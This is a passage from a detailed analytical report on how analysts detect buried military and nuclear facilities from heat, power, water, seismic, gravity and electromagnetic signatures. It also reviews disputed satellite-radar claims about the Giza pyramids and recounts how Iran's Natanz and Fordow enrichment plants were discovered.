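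In winter, melted snow can reveal warm ground that a thermal camera misses. The US Geological Survey maps warm ground in Yellowstone from snow-free patches in high-resolution satellite images, because Landsat's thermal pixels are too coarse to show small areas. Stolarczyk's US patent, *Radio system for characterizing and outlining underground industrial developments and facilities*, mentions a shallow tunnel revealed by unusual snowmelt along its centre line. Depth removes this sign, because the 2 W per square metre that might leak through 30 m of rock would need about three weeks to melt 10 cm of fresh snow, and the weather usually changes before then.

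Thermal images can also reveal shallow voids that contain no heat source, because the ground above them warms and cools at a different rate from the ground around it. Howard, Wright and Howard say in *Enhancing Deep Cavity Detection Using Orthogonal Measurement Techniques*, an American research summary, that detecting deeper voids requires combining thermal imaging with other methods.

A site does not always need a separate ventilation shaft. Stolarczyk describes two common layouts. In one, a fan near the entrance pushes air through the tunnels to an exhaust at the far end. In the other, ducts carry fresh air to the working area and the used air flows back out of the entrance. The second layout avoids digging a shaft, but it concentrates the exhaust at the entrance, and the ducts take up space in the tunnel. Protecting a shaft can make it more conspicuous. For example, Albright and colleagues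 observed that Iran had put concrete pads over the shafts at Fordow before the United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

### Thermal images of nuclear plants

Few published studies examine heat from buried plants, so most of the evidence comes from surface buildings at known nuclear sites. Heat should be easier to detect there, because the roofs are thin and analysts know where to look.

*Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examines the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. The plant was a very hot target because it enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, an old method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. In two Landsat images, from 1991 and 1994, the roofs of the three process buildings were 11 to 22 degrees warmer than the scene average. Bernstein calculated that the heat inside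 would keep the roofs about 6 degrees above the air temperature even on a hot summer day. Sunshine could add 10 to 15 degrees, and a steady wind of 24 km/h could remove about 15.

Between 1991 and 1994, the operators shut down most of one building. Its roof was 0.6 degrees cooler than the warmest roof in 1991 and 4 degrees cooler in 1994, but Bernstein estimated that the supplier's image processing could account for about 2 degrees of the change. The images therefore established that the plant was hot, but not that one building had stopped. Bernstein thought Landsat was of little use for centrifuge plants, which need about a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the roof area for the same output.

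A later test at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, supports that judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, a study from Beyond Parallel, a CSIS programme on Korea, compared 29 Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 with outside experts' assessments of what was running at the time. It found no strong heat pattern at the reactors when they were off, but sometimes only a weak one when they were on. The results were much worse for the centrifuge plant, which a UN panel judged to have run continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. The plant's heat pattern was weak or barely visible in 13 of those 25 months.

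The months with strong heat readings at the centrifuge plant also follow the seasons. None fell in December, January or February, although a building heated from inside should stand out best against cold ground. Beyond Parallel warns that the plant's dark, closely spaced roofs can create pockets of heat, so the images may show heat from the sun as much as heat from the centrifuges. Night images would help to separate the two.

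Ordinary photographs taken after snowfall gave a clearer result. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, describes an image of 31 January 2025 in which snow had melted over one of the plant's two centrifuge halls but not the other. The hall still covered in snow was either idle or better insulated.

Insulation may also explain why the surface of the older reactor at Yongbyon was colder than the nearby river on 21 December 2025. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* puts the reactor's surface at −5 to −6 °C and the river at between 0 and −1 °C. North Korea had replaced and repainted the building's walls and roof a few months earlier. The analyst, Bruce Songhak Chung, thinks that the crews installed thermal cladding, but could not tell whether they wanted to save heat or hide it from satellites.

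The new roof may also look colder than it is. Shiny metal emits less infrared radiation than old concrete at the same temperature, and Bernstein estimated that a 5 percent change in emissivity shifts the apparent temperature by 2 or 3 degrees. Whatever the explanation, cladding a roof changes the path the heat takes but not the amount. The reactor was still releasing heat in late January, when Chung found melted snow and ice along the riverbank where the cooling water comes out.

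Sharper thermal images should reduce some of these errors. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a trial in which analysts and students combined HotSat-1 images with optical ones and concluded that an apparently dormant North Korean reactor was probably running. They already knew where the reactor was, which made the task much easier than finding an unknown vent on a mountainside.

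### Electricity

A 1 MW site draws about 29 amperes at 20,000 volts, which thin wires on wooden poles can carry, so its power line looks much like one that serves a village. A 100 MW site needs a high-voltage line with tall towers, a cleared strip beneath it and a substation, the fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage. Optical satellites can easily see the towers, cleared strip and substation. The equipment limits how much power a site can draw but does not show how much the site is using.

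Missing equipment can be more informative than equipment that is present. American strikes in June 2025 destroyed transformers and generators at Natanz, and CSIS cited Iran's failure to replace them as part of its evidence that enrichment there had stopped.

Burying the cable removes the poles, but it costs several times as much at high voltage and leaves a strip of disturbed soil that can take years to fade. Partial burial can also point towards the site. In July 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security found power lines at Pickaxe Mountain that went underground as they approached a probable ventilation shaft, according to the Arabic-language outlet Noon Post. A road climbed to the same place. The Institute considered the arrangement consistent with underground industrial halls but could not confirm its function.

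A buried cable still produces a magnetic field if its currents don't exactly cancel. Developers of an airborne sensor told Happer and colleagues that it could detect power lines up to 40 km away and as deep as 100 m below ground. It could locate them to within 5 m from a height of 100 m, which no satellite can do. A small sensor on the ground would reveal more, including when the site is busy and what sort of equipment distorts the current, but someone would have to install it on or beside the line.

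A site with its own generators needs no external power line. A diesel generator turns only about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a site that generates 1 MW has to get rid of about 2.5 MW of heat, together with the exhaust gas. It also burns about 6,000 litres of fuel a day, or one 30,000-litre tanker load every five days. Operators can stockpile fuel before a crisis, which suits a command post that expects to be cut off for a few weeks. A plant that runs on generators all year has hotter vents and regular tanker traffic.

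### Water

Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Removing 1 MW with a 10°C rise takes 24 litres a second, which fits easily through a pipe 20 cm across. The site must then discharge or cool the warm water. A river hides the flow in summer, but in winter the warm discharge keeps a patch free of ice. At Yongbyon, Beyond Parallel found a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe when the rest of the river was frozen. A cooling tower doesn't need a river, but it evaporates about 35 tonnes of water a day for each megawatt and can produce a visible plume in cold air.

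Warm water is a good guide to whether a large reactor is running. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that heat in the discharged water or the air from cooling towers shows whether a reactor is on and can be correlated with its power. But warm discharge can have more than one cause. 38 North saw heavy warm discharge from Yongbyon's newer light-water reactor, with few interruptions, from November 2023 to early 2025. It interpreted this as probable testing before full operation and could not tell whether the reactor contained fuel.

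An underground reservoir can postpone the discharge of waste heat. Ten thousand cubic metres of water can absorb 1 MW for about 19 days while warming by 40 degrees. But digging a cavern of that volume, equal to four Olympic swimming pools, adds about 15,000 cubic metres of spoil, and the water eventually has to be cooled.

Drainage from a tunnel portal is easy to misread because tunnels below the water table leak whether or not anyone is using them. One of the eastern portals at Pickaxe Mountain leaked for years during construction. To interpret the drainage, an analyst needs to know the water's temperature and whether its flow follows working hours.

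### Communications and deliveries

Operators can move a site's radio signals elsewhere by running a cable to a distant antenna, but they then depend on a line that an enemy can cut. Satellites can see the cable trench while crews are digging it but little of it afterwards, so a lack of radio signals from a site is weak evidence that it is empty.

Stolarczyk points out that metal cables re-radiate radio waves from distant transmitters, and that a receiver at the surface can detect these signals. The receiver detected a shallow vault in New Mexico and the Yucca Mountain tunnel in Nevada. In both cases the operators could bring their equipment close to the site.

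Deliveries can reveal activity where heat does not. Special railcars used to visit Yongbyon's enrichment plant two or three times a year, possibly with chemicals, and stay for about four weeks, according to an Asia Business Daily report on findings by the website 38 North. An analyst with one image a month would catch most of these visits, but even daily images would probably miss a lorry that comes once and leaves within an hour.

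Working at night avoids optical cameras, but satellites can detect the lights. An American weather satellite recorded lights on the road between Yongbyon's reactors and its reprocessing laboratory at 1:30 a.m. on 28 January 2026, and Daily NK interpreted them as vehicle headlights. The satellite's pixels are about 750 m across, so the lights could have had another source.

### Quiet sites and their purpose

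A missile store needs some lighting, a few guards and dry air, so its flows of air, heat, power and water may be no larger than a farm's. The same can be true of a small enrichment plant that uses centrifuges. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 of them. Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,400 kWh per unit, according to Bernstein, or 1.4 MW on average if the work takes a year. Centrifuges use about a tenth of that energy, so they need only about 140 kW, and modern ones need less.

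Air could remove the plant's 140 kW of heat through a duct about a metre across, and the rock could absorb more than a third of that heat for the first year. The plant would also need about eight tonnes of uranium gas, which one lorry can carry. An analyst looking for a substation and a busy access road would miss such a plant.

A shaft 2.6 m across can remove 1 MW of heat, enough at the same energy use for about 36,000 separative work units a year, or seven times the work in the example above. If the single probable ventilation shaft at Pickaxe Mountain is that wide, the absence of others is only weak evidence against enrichment there, although the Institute doubts that one shaft could support it.

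38 North's *More Underground Facilities Near Yongbyon* (2020) describes a small site near Yongbyon, a tunnel 10 m wide dug into a low hill in the workers' district between 2004 and 2006. 38 North found no power lines running into it, which suggested that the local supply could meet its needs, and no external vents, though air could enter through the portal. Undisturbed snow covered the entrance and the hillside in February 2020, so the tunnel was probably idle. Without vents or power lines to interpret, the analysts could not tell whether it was meant for storage, civil defence or the nuclear programme.

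Larger flows narrow down what a facility could be doing. High power use with few staff suggests machinery, while a full car park, several antennas and little waste heat fit a headquarters better. The timing of a flow can identify an activity more precisely than the flow's size can. 38 North associates past campaigns at Yongbyon's reprocessing laboratory, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, with several weeks of continuous smoke from the nearby steam plant. Intermittent smoke could mean waste treatment or preparation for another campaign.

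Heat alone rarely shows what is happening inside a facility. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) reports a thermal image in which the laboratory's main building and ventilation building were warm, which confirmed that something was happening inside. A Beyond Parallel thermal analysis described the same laboratory and the centrifuge plant only as "occupied, but not necessarily operational". 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reports more heat at the enrichment plant, but analysts could not tell whether it came from running centrifuges or from maintenance. They also could not tell whether the plant was making low-enriched uranium for reactors or highly enriched uranium for bombs, since the same kind of machine can make both and gives off much the same heat.

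## Sensing through rock: seismic, gravity, magnetic and radar methods

Analysts would depend less on roofs, vents and smoke if they could measure what lies under the rock. Vibration travels through rock well, unlike light and radar, and gravity and slowly changing magnetic fields pass through it almost unhindered. An empty room reflects seismic waves, conducts electricity differently from the surrounding rock and slightly weakens gravity because mass is missing. Machines inside it add vibration and magnetic noise. Geophysicists look for similar effects when searching for ore, oil and old mine workings. These signals weaken quickly with distance, so most instruments work only on the ground above a site or close to it.

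### Vibration

A geophone is a small sensor, often mounted on a spike, that turns ground motion into a voltage. Happer and colleagues expected frequencies of about 10 to 250 Hz to be the most useful for monitoring machinery, much of which has a recognisable spectrum. An analyst needs at least three geophones to locate a machine. More are better, especially if the machine lies inside the area they cover.

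The calculated surface speed 100 m from a machine that puts 1 watt of vibration into the ground is about 2.5 micrometres a second. Without absorption, the speed would be inversely proportional to distance. At 100 Hz, with mid-range figures for hard rock, absorption also removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining vibration every 320 m. The ground would move at about 0.1 micrometres a second at 500 m, 0.01 at 1 km and 0.0002 at 2 km. A good geophone's own noise is about 0.003 micrometres a second in a band 1 Hz wide, so it could detect the machine at 1 km but not at 2 km. Many pumps and fans would put much less than a watt into the rock. Lower frequencies carry further but locate the source less precisely, because the uncertainty is roughly one wavelength, which in solid rock is 50 m at 100 Hz and 170 m at 30 Hz.

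Tunnel-boring machines are far louder. Litton, an American defence contractor, detected one running at 1 MW about 50 m down by pointing a laser at the ground above it. A laser vibrometer measures the tiny frequency shift in light reflected from a moving surface, so it needs no sensor in the ground. But turbulent air distorts the beam. The laser's noise was about 30 times a geophone's even in the calmest air, and 300 to 1,000 times in daytime turbulence. Happer and colleagues judged ordinary laser measurements of the ground impractical beyond a fraction of a kilometre, but rated lasers on aircraft or satellites as promising, apparently because exhaust stacks, ducts and transformers shake much more than the ground does. A well-hidden site may not have an exposed stack to aim at.

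Crews can also generate seismic waves with explosives or heavy vibrating machines and record the echoes. The boundary between rock and air reflects these waves very efficiently, and crews can use the echoes to work out a room's size, shape and depth. A wave 50 m long, however, reveals little about an 8 m tunnel. In *Tunnel Detection*, an earlier JASON report prompted by North Korean tunnelling, Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain (1980) calculated that a wave suited to a tunnel of 1 m radius is 6.3 m long, with a frequency of about 720 Hz in solid granite.

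Waves that short also reflect from natural cracks. In weathered granite, a clay-filled crack a few centimetres wide can reflect up to 90% of a seismic wave's power, so an ordinary hillside may produce many echoes that look like those from tunnels. Vesecky and colleagues favoured lowering the sources and sensors down boreholes to the tunnel's depth, below the most weathered rock. That requires bringing a drilling rig to the site, which only inspectors or an occupying army are likely to be able to do.

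### Gravity

Gravity is slightly weaker above a tunnel than above solid rock. Directly over a long, level tunnel,

gravity deficit = 2π × G × rock density × radius² ÷ depth,

where G is the gravitational constant and the depth is measured to the tunnel's centre. For a tunnel of 4 m radius, 80 m down in rock of 2,700 kg per cubic metre, the deficit is

2π × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 2,700 × 4² ÷ 80 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ m/s².

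The deficit is about 23 microgal (1 microgal is 10⁻⁸ m/s²), or one part in 43 million of the Earth's gravity.

| Instrument | Smallest signal it can usefully detect | Signal from the example tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Portable gravimeter standing on the ground | about 10 microgal | 23 microgal |
| Gravimeter in a moving car | about 1,000 microgal, perhaps 100 with improvements | 23 microgal |
| Gravimeter in an aircraft 100 m up | about 1,000 microgal | 10 microgal |
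| Gravity satellite 250 km up | about 1,000 microgal, averaged over 100 km | 0.00001 microgal for 1 km of tunnel |

The figure for portable instruments comes from Legge's *Subterranean Information from Gravity* in the *Australian Army Journal*, and those for cars and aircraft come from Happer and colleagues. The satellite row uses the design goals of GOCE, a European gravity mission that ended in 2013. No lens can focus gravity, so the smallest detail a gravity map can show is roughly as wide as the distance to the source. From orbit, a tunnel's signal is blurred over hundreds of kilometres of ground.

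A surveyor on the ground could detect the example tunnel, though not easily. Gravity falls by about 3 microgal for every centimetre of height, so an error of 7.5 cm in the instrument's elevation would produce a false signal as large as the tunnel's. Spring gravimeters, the usual portable kind, drift by up to about 20 microgal a day. The deficit is still half as strong 80 m to either side of the tunnel, so the crew needs a line of measurements several hundred metres long to find the deficit's edges. Differences in geology can also produce a similar signal. If soil is 700 kg per cubic metre lighter than rock, an extra metre of soil in place of rock lowers gravity by about 29 microgal.

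Large halls are easier to detect. A hall 240 m long, 20 m wide and 10 m high would reduce gravity by about 75 microgal if its centre were 80 m down, but by only about 12 microgal at 250 m. Legge's own demonstration was over a road tunnel about 20 m beneath a street in Canberra, where two hours of measurements showed a reduction of about 1,000 microgal. Legge knows of no documented case of an army using gravity to find underground structures in war.

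Aircraft shake far too much for an ordinary gravimeter, but a gradiometer avoids much of the problem by measuring the difference in gravity between two nearby points, since the shaking affects both equally. Gravity gradients are measured in eötvös, each equal to a change of 0.1 microgal per metre. The example tunnel produces about 2.8 eötvös at the surface and 0.6 at an aircraft 100 m up. Happer and colleagues reported that ship and aircraft instruments could detect 0.5 to 1 eötvös and thought that several gradiometers on drones could become a powerful way to find underground sites. Legge puts the threshold for commercial instruments at about 10 eötvös, which would make the tunnel undetectable even from the ground.

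DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build an airborne gravity system to find and map tunnels, bunkers and caches from a helicopter or drone, according to Beidel's *Secret tunnels can't hide from gravity*. Gizmodo reported that Lockheed Martin won a 12-month, $4.8 million contract for a prototype in 2010. Legge still describes gravity surveys by drone as a future development.

Recent work has concentrated on quantum sensors, which measure gravity by timing the fall of clouds of very cold atoms. In 2022 researchers at the University of Birmingham used one to detect a utility tunnel outdoors, at a depth of one metre according to The Engineer's *Quantum gravity gradiometer makes first find outside lab*. Laser Focus World's *Quantum gravity gradient sensor detects outdoor tunnel* reports that the sensor had an uncertainty of 20 eötvös after ten minutes. Random error shrinks with the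 square root of the measuring time, so reaching 1 eötvös would take nearly three days at each point, even without drift.

A European project is making such instruments easier to use outdoors. Janvier, Myneni and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary metrological assessment for a field differential quantum gravimeter*, report that a new instrument agreed with reference devices to within 10 microgal and 30 eötvös in 2025 tests, and worked between 18 and 35 °C without air conditioning. The project planned field surveys for mid-2026, and Capponi, Sampietro and colleagues (2026), in *Field Deployment of a Differential Quantum Gravimeter on a Robotic Multi-Physics Platform*, describe mounting the sensor on a ground robot. Legge points out that cold atoms fall the same way as any other mass. The main advantage of cold-atom instruments is stability over months, which would help someone monitor one spot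 for new digging but would not extend the detection range.

### Magnetic and electromagnetic fields

Motors and transformers produce weak magnetic fields that alternate at the frequency of the power supply or the speed of the machine. These fields pass easily through soil and rock but weaken with the cube of the distance. At a satellite 500 km away, the field would be 125 million times weaker than at 1 km from the machine.

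Happer and colleagues calculated that a source with a magnetic moment of 1 ampere square metre, about that of a one-square-metre loop of wire carrying one ampere, produces 10⁻¹⁶ tesla at 1 km. Commercial coils can detect that after averaging for about 100 seconds. The larger obstacle is natural magnetic noise from lightning and from electric currents in the upper atmosphere. Happer's panel did not know how strong the fields around real facilities are and recommended starting with measurements of ordinary commercial machinery. It thought static magnetism, such as that of steel in the walls, was unlikely to help because the iron content of natural rock varies too much.

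Surveyors can also send low-frequency radio waves into the ground and look for places where the induced currents change. The waves weaken to about 37% over a distance called the skin depth:

skin depth in metres = 500 × √(resistivity ÷ frequency).

At 10 kHz the skin depth is about 160 m in granite-like rock with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-metres, but only 27 m in chalk at 30 ohm-metres. Even when the signal reaches a tunnel, detection is difficult because a small, deep void hardly changes the currents at the surface. In the experience of oil and mineral prospectors, a tunnel is detectable up to about three times its diameter away, or 24 m for an 8 m tunnel.

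Advanced Power Technologies, an American contractor, believed that better processing could double or triple that range. It located a 2.5 m mining tunnel 25 m down in Alaska almost exactly. It then tried a 5 m tunnel 55 to 60 m down in Texas, dug for a cancelled particle accelerator. A test in 1995 gave an accurate depth, but the first results of a later run were less encouraging. The company knew where both tunnels were. Even a tripled range would be about 72 m for an 8 m tunnel, short of the 80 m in the gravity example.

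The detectors in these tests stood 4 m apart. Covering a square kilometre at that spacing takes more than 60,000 measurements, which Happer and colleagues considered prohibitive. Groundwater also spoils the results, and a site's owner could block the method cheaply. The contractor's most ambitious test used a radio beam to vary the natural currents roughly 100 km above Alaska, making the upper atmosphere act as the transmitter. The test detected a mine tunnel, but the receivers still had to stand directly above it.

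### Ground-penetrating radar

A ground-penetrating radar sends pulses down from an antenna on or just above the surface and times the echoes. It works well for finding pipes and graves but has a range of only a few metres in sand or soil, according to IBTimes UK's *Egyptian Pyramid Believed to Conceal Colossal Underground Complex 3,500 Feet Beneath*. Vesecky and colleagues compared radio and seismic waves with wavelengths of about 3 m in solid granite. The radio waves lost 2.2 decibels per metre and the seismic waves lost 0.13. A loss of 10 decibels reduces a wave's power to a tenth.

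A pulse travels 160 m to a tunnel 80 m down and back. At those attenuation rates, a seismic pulse would lose 21 decibels and return with nearly 1% of its power, before any loss from spreading out. A radio pulse would lose 352 decibels, a factor of about 10³⁵, which no transmitter could overcome. Cold polar ice is the main exception, since radar can penetrate several kilometres of it to measure its thickness.

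### Getting close enough

Happer and colleagues concluded that sensing from a distance was feasible but mostly difficult, and that hidden sensors near a site would yield more. They put the range of seismic imaging and gravity gradiometry at around 100 m. They suggested dropping spiked geophones from aircraft at night, then using radar to locate the geophones and collect their data at up to a few hundred bits a second.

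Large perimeters make this harder. If the barrier planned at Behjatabad enclosed a circle, a geophone just outside it would be almost 4 km from the centre, well beyond the 1 km range calculated above. At Pickaxe Mountain the equivalent distance would be about 900 m, at the edge of that range.

Later official publications give little detail on how far the technology has come. *MASINT* (2022), a primer from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists underground facilities among the things that vibrations, magnetic and electric fields or disturbances in gravity may reveal, but it gives no ranges or success rates. *Enhanced Tunnel Detection with Multiple Sensor Technologies*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, combined simulated magnetic, gravity and radar readings with maps of places along the southern US border where smugglers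 could hide a tunnel. It therefore tested the software rather than detection in the field.

### Claims about satellite radar

A satellite's radar pulse can enter an open portal. Happer and colleagues proposed a program to find portals from the delay as the pulse travels down the tunnel and back, though they had tried it only on simulated data. Biondi and Malanga (2022) made the much bolder claim of looking through the rock itself. In *Synthetic Aperture Radar Doppler Tomography Reveals Details of Undiscovered High-Resolution Internal Structure*, they wrote that they had mapped unknown structures inside the Great Pyramid of Giza from orbit. In March 2025 their team announced far larger ones under the neighbouring pyramid of Khafre, including eight vertical shafts, two cubes 90 m across and a water system more than 640 m down, according to TRT World's *Is there a secret city under the Giza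 Pyramids?* The Washington Times (2025) reported that the team had not published this work in a journal or had it peer-reviewed.

Lawrence Conyers, a specialist in ground-penetrating radar at the University of Denver, replied that any radar can penetrate only to a limited depth. That is correct, but Biondi and Malanga had conceded it. They say they measure tiny movements of the surface as background seismic waves shake the structure, and work out the interior from those. A technical analysis in the Metabunk forum thread *Claim* also notes that the penetration argument therefore does not address their method.

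A stronger objection is that the movements are too small. Even at the noisier end of Happer and colleagues' range for natural ground vibration, the surface moves only about half a nanometre at 10 to 100 Hz. A radar with a 3 cm wavelength measures movement from the phase of the echo, and one degree of phase corresponds to about 40 micrometres, roughly 80,000 times that movement. If Cairo's traffic made the ground a hundred times noisier, the movement would still be hundreds of times too small. Ocean waves cause larger tremors, but their wavelengths in rock are kilometres long, too long to outline a 90 m cube. Happer and colleagues had considered using natural seismic waves with sensors on the ground, and thought that imaging a facility that way might take years.

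Physicists can look inside stone structures by counting muons, particles from cosmic rays that penetrate deep into stone. In the 1960s Luis Alvarez put muon detectors beneath Khafre's pyramid and found no unknown chambers. Muons arrive from above, so the experiment could not show what lay below the detectors, and a spy would have to get a detector underneath a bunker to use this method.

On 10 August 2026 the journal *Remote Sensing* retracted the Great Pyramid paper, citing "serious methodological flaws and statistical errors". The retraction notice records that Biondi and Malanga disagree. Retraction Watch reported the decision three weeks later in *Journal retracts paper claiming network of corridors inside the Great Pyramid* (2026). The retraction does not cover the announcement about Khafre, which rests on the same kind of analysis, or a 2022 paper by Biondi on volcanoes, which Morley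 and colleagues cite in their review as an example of progress in detecting what lies underground.

Sarah Parcak, an archaeologist who works with satellite images, said in National Geographic's *Is there really a secret city under Egypt's pyramids?* that she could make such images look almost any way she wanted. One suggestion on Metabunk for addressing that doubt was to scan bare bedrock elsewhere on the Giza plateau as a control, which would show whether the processing produces shafts where nobody has built anything.

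## How Natanz and Fordow were found

Western governments found Iran's two buried uranium enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, by combining satellite photographs with human informants and evidence of what Iran was buying. As far as is publicly known, instruments that sense through rock played no part. Natanz was dug as a huge open pit and stayed secret for one or two years after the digging began. Fordow looked like any of Iran's many military tunnels and stayed secret for about seven years.

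### The pits at Natanz

Natanz is a cut-and-cover site about 40 km south-east of Kashan. Construction began in 2001, according to Iran Watch's profile *Natanz*. Crews dug pits for two centrifuge halls and a smaller service building beside them. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, measured each hall at about 190 m by 170 m and the service building at about 7,700 square metres. Even if the pits were only 10 m deep, they would have produced about 720,000 cubic metres of earth, fifteen times as much as a kilometre of tunnel at Pickaxe Mountain. Each hall would have covered about 36 pixels in a Landsat image with 30 m pixels.

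Iran depended more on a cover story than on camouflage. Jafarzadeh (2002), the American spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, said in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* that officials passed the work off as a project to hold back the desert. By his account, the Atomic Energy Organization ran the project through a front company called Kala Electric. It told the governor's office in Kashan so little that the two quarrelled, and the site's managers refused entry even to the province's deputy governor. The story might have satisfied neighbours, but it could not explain why a desert project needed concrete walls, which press reports put at more than two metres thick.

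### Who knew first

Many accounts credit the exiles with discovering Natanz because they announced it at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control researcher, disputed this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relied mainly on Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, who wrote in December 2002 that American analysts had been growing more suspicious of Natanz for about a year because of sharp reconnaissance images and procurement information. Around the middle of 2002, the United States gave the IAEA the site's exact coordinates, and a few of the agency's staff in Vienna began checking them against commercial images. Lewis thinks the Americans timed this so that the photographs would look as incriminating as possible.

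Procurement evidence probably explains how analysts recognised a large hole as an enrichment plant. Iran's centrifuges were allegedly based on European designs supplied by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which Lewis cites, says that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the network's customers. An analyst who knew that Iran was buying centrifuge technology would have been looking for a building to put it in.

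American officials had a motive to deny that a group of exiles had made the discovery first. But Hibbs published his account within months, and Lewis notes that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, put the American briefing nearly three months before the press conference, which would be in May. Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, though even he and Gerami wrote only that the briefing "reportedly" happened. However, according to IAEA (2003), an extract from the minutes of the agency's board that Iran Watch reproduces, the information came to the agency's attention in September 2002. ElBaradei first raised it with Iran that month, and he may have preferred not to mention an intelligence briefing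 in front of the board.

The exiles were right about the location and secrecy of Natanz but wrong about its purpose. They described it as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). Jafarzadeh also expected the buildings to be finished in three months, but the main halls needed far longer.

It is still uncertain where the exiles got their information. They cited sources inside the Iranian government, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* notes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed them the evidence. Details such as the quarrel with the governor's office look more like gossip from local officials than something learned from a photograph, but a foreign service with its own informants could have supplied those too.

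### What the open halls showed

The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a private group, then used the exiles' rough directions to find the site in a commercial archive and bought an image taken on 16 September 2002. When it published the image in December, it said the site was unlikely to be the fuel fabrication plant the exiles had described and was more probably for enrichment, most likely with centrifuges. It based this judgment on the buildings and on other sources, some of them confidential, so it did not identify the plant's purpose from the image alone.

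Because the roofs were still open, Albright and Hinderstein could estimate how many centrifuges the Natanz plant would hold. The two halls had a combined floor area of more than 60,000 square metres, and a centrifuge needs roughly one square metre, so they put the capacity at about 50,000. Iran had told the IAEA that it planned more than 50,000. Their estimate was close to Iran's figure, but they published it three weeks after inspectors first visited and may already have heard a number.

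Their estimate of the plant's output was much less accurate. They assumed that each centrifuge could do up to 5 separative work units a year, for a total of up to 250,000. Iran Watch's profile implies that Iran's first model, the IR-1, has produced less than one. At that rate, 50,000 centrifuges would produce less than 50,000 units a year, under a fifth of the estimate. They also could not tell from the floor area how quickly Iran could fill it. In November 2009, almost seven years after the first inspection, Iran had installed fewer than 9,000 centrifuges in the underground plant.

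The large halls at Natanz were visible from above only until builders buried them. In February 2003, cranes and cement trucks were still working on the roofs. Lewis (2004), in *Iranian Enrichment Facility at Natanz*, compared images from August 2002 and July 2004. By the later date, builders had covered all three buildings with earth and put a small building over the entrance ramp. An analyst who first looked at Natanz in 2005 would have seen some surface buildings and disturbed ground, and could not have measured the halls.

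People also disagreed about why Iran was burying the plant. In 2002 Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, argued that Iran had never meant to declare it as part of a peaceful programme. Albright and Hinderstein thought the most likely reason was protection from air attack, and noted that the shape of the entrance tunnel would shield the halls from a direct hit. They also thought the plant was far larger than a weapons programme needed, which fitted Iran's claim that it wanted fuel for power reactors. But a fraction of the same machines could have made material for bombs, so the size of the halls could not show what Iran intended.

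### What inspectors added

ElBaradei asked Iran about Natanz at the IAEA's general conference in September 2002. The two sides agreed on an October visit, but Iran did not receive him until 21 February 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). During that visit Iran declared two plants at Natanz for the first time, the large underground plant and a pilot plant.

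The pilot plant, which stood above ground in a group of white-roofed buildings, was more surprising than the buried halls. It already had about 160 centrifuges installed and parts for another thousand. Arms Control Today (2003) reported that Natanz was more advanced than the IAEA had realised. The buried halls had drawn most of the attention but were still under construction. The photographs could show their pits in detail but could not show the centrifuges under the pilot plant's ordinary roof.

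The visit also led to Kalaye Electric, apparently the front company Jafarzadeh had named. Citing open sources, IAEA officials asked about its Tehran workshop. Iran admitted making centrifuge components there but initially refused to let inspectors in to take samples. Inspectors got into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May. Overhead images would not have distinguished it from the city's other workshops.

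Secrecy about Natanz did not by itself break Iran's inspection agreement, because rules dating from 1976 required Iran to provide design information only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. On 26 February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, known as modified Code 3.1, which required it to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Because of that rule, the date construction began at Fordow later became contentious.

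### A missile battery and an informant

Western intelligence agencies expected a second plant. Inspectors at Natanz made it hard for Iran to produce weapons-grade uranium there unnoticed, so it would need another site if it wanted to keep the option of a bomb. A senior American official gave this reasoning to reporters in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) and said that intelligence services had been looking for such a site for several years.

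In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). A Guardian report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, describes what followed. Analysts tried to work out what the missiles were protecting, and satellite images began to show heavy excavation in the side of the mountain. Governments photographed the site more often, in what a British official compared to a "stake-out of a building", but it was still only one of several suspect places on their list.

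Analysts disagreed about the site's purpose. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some were convinced it was nuclear, while others warned that it might be a decoy to draw attention from work elsewhere. Iran had many places worth defending with missiles, and Paul Brannan, who analysed imagery for the Institute, said that Iran's military maintained hundreds of similar tunnels.

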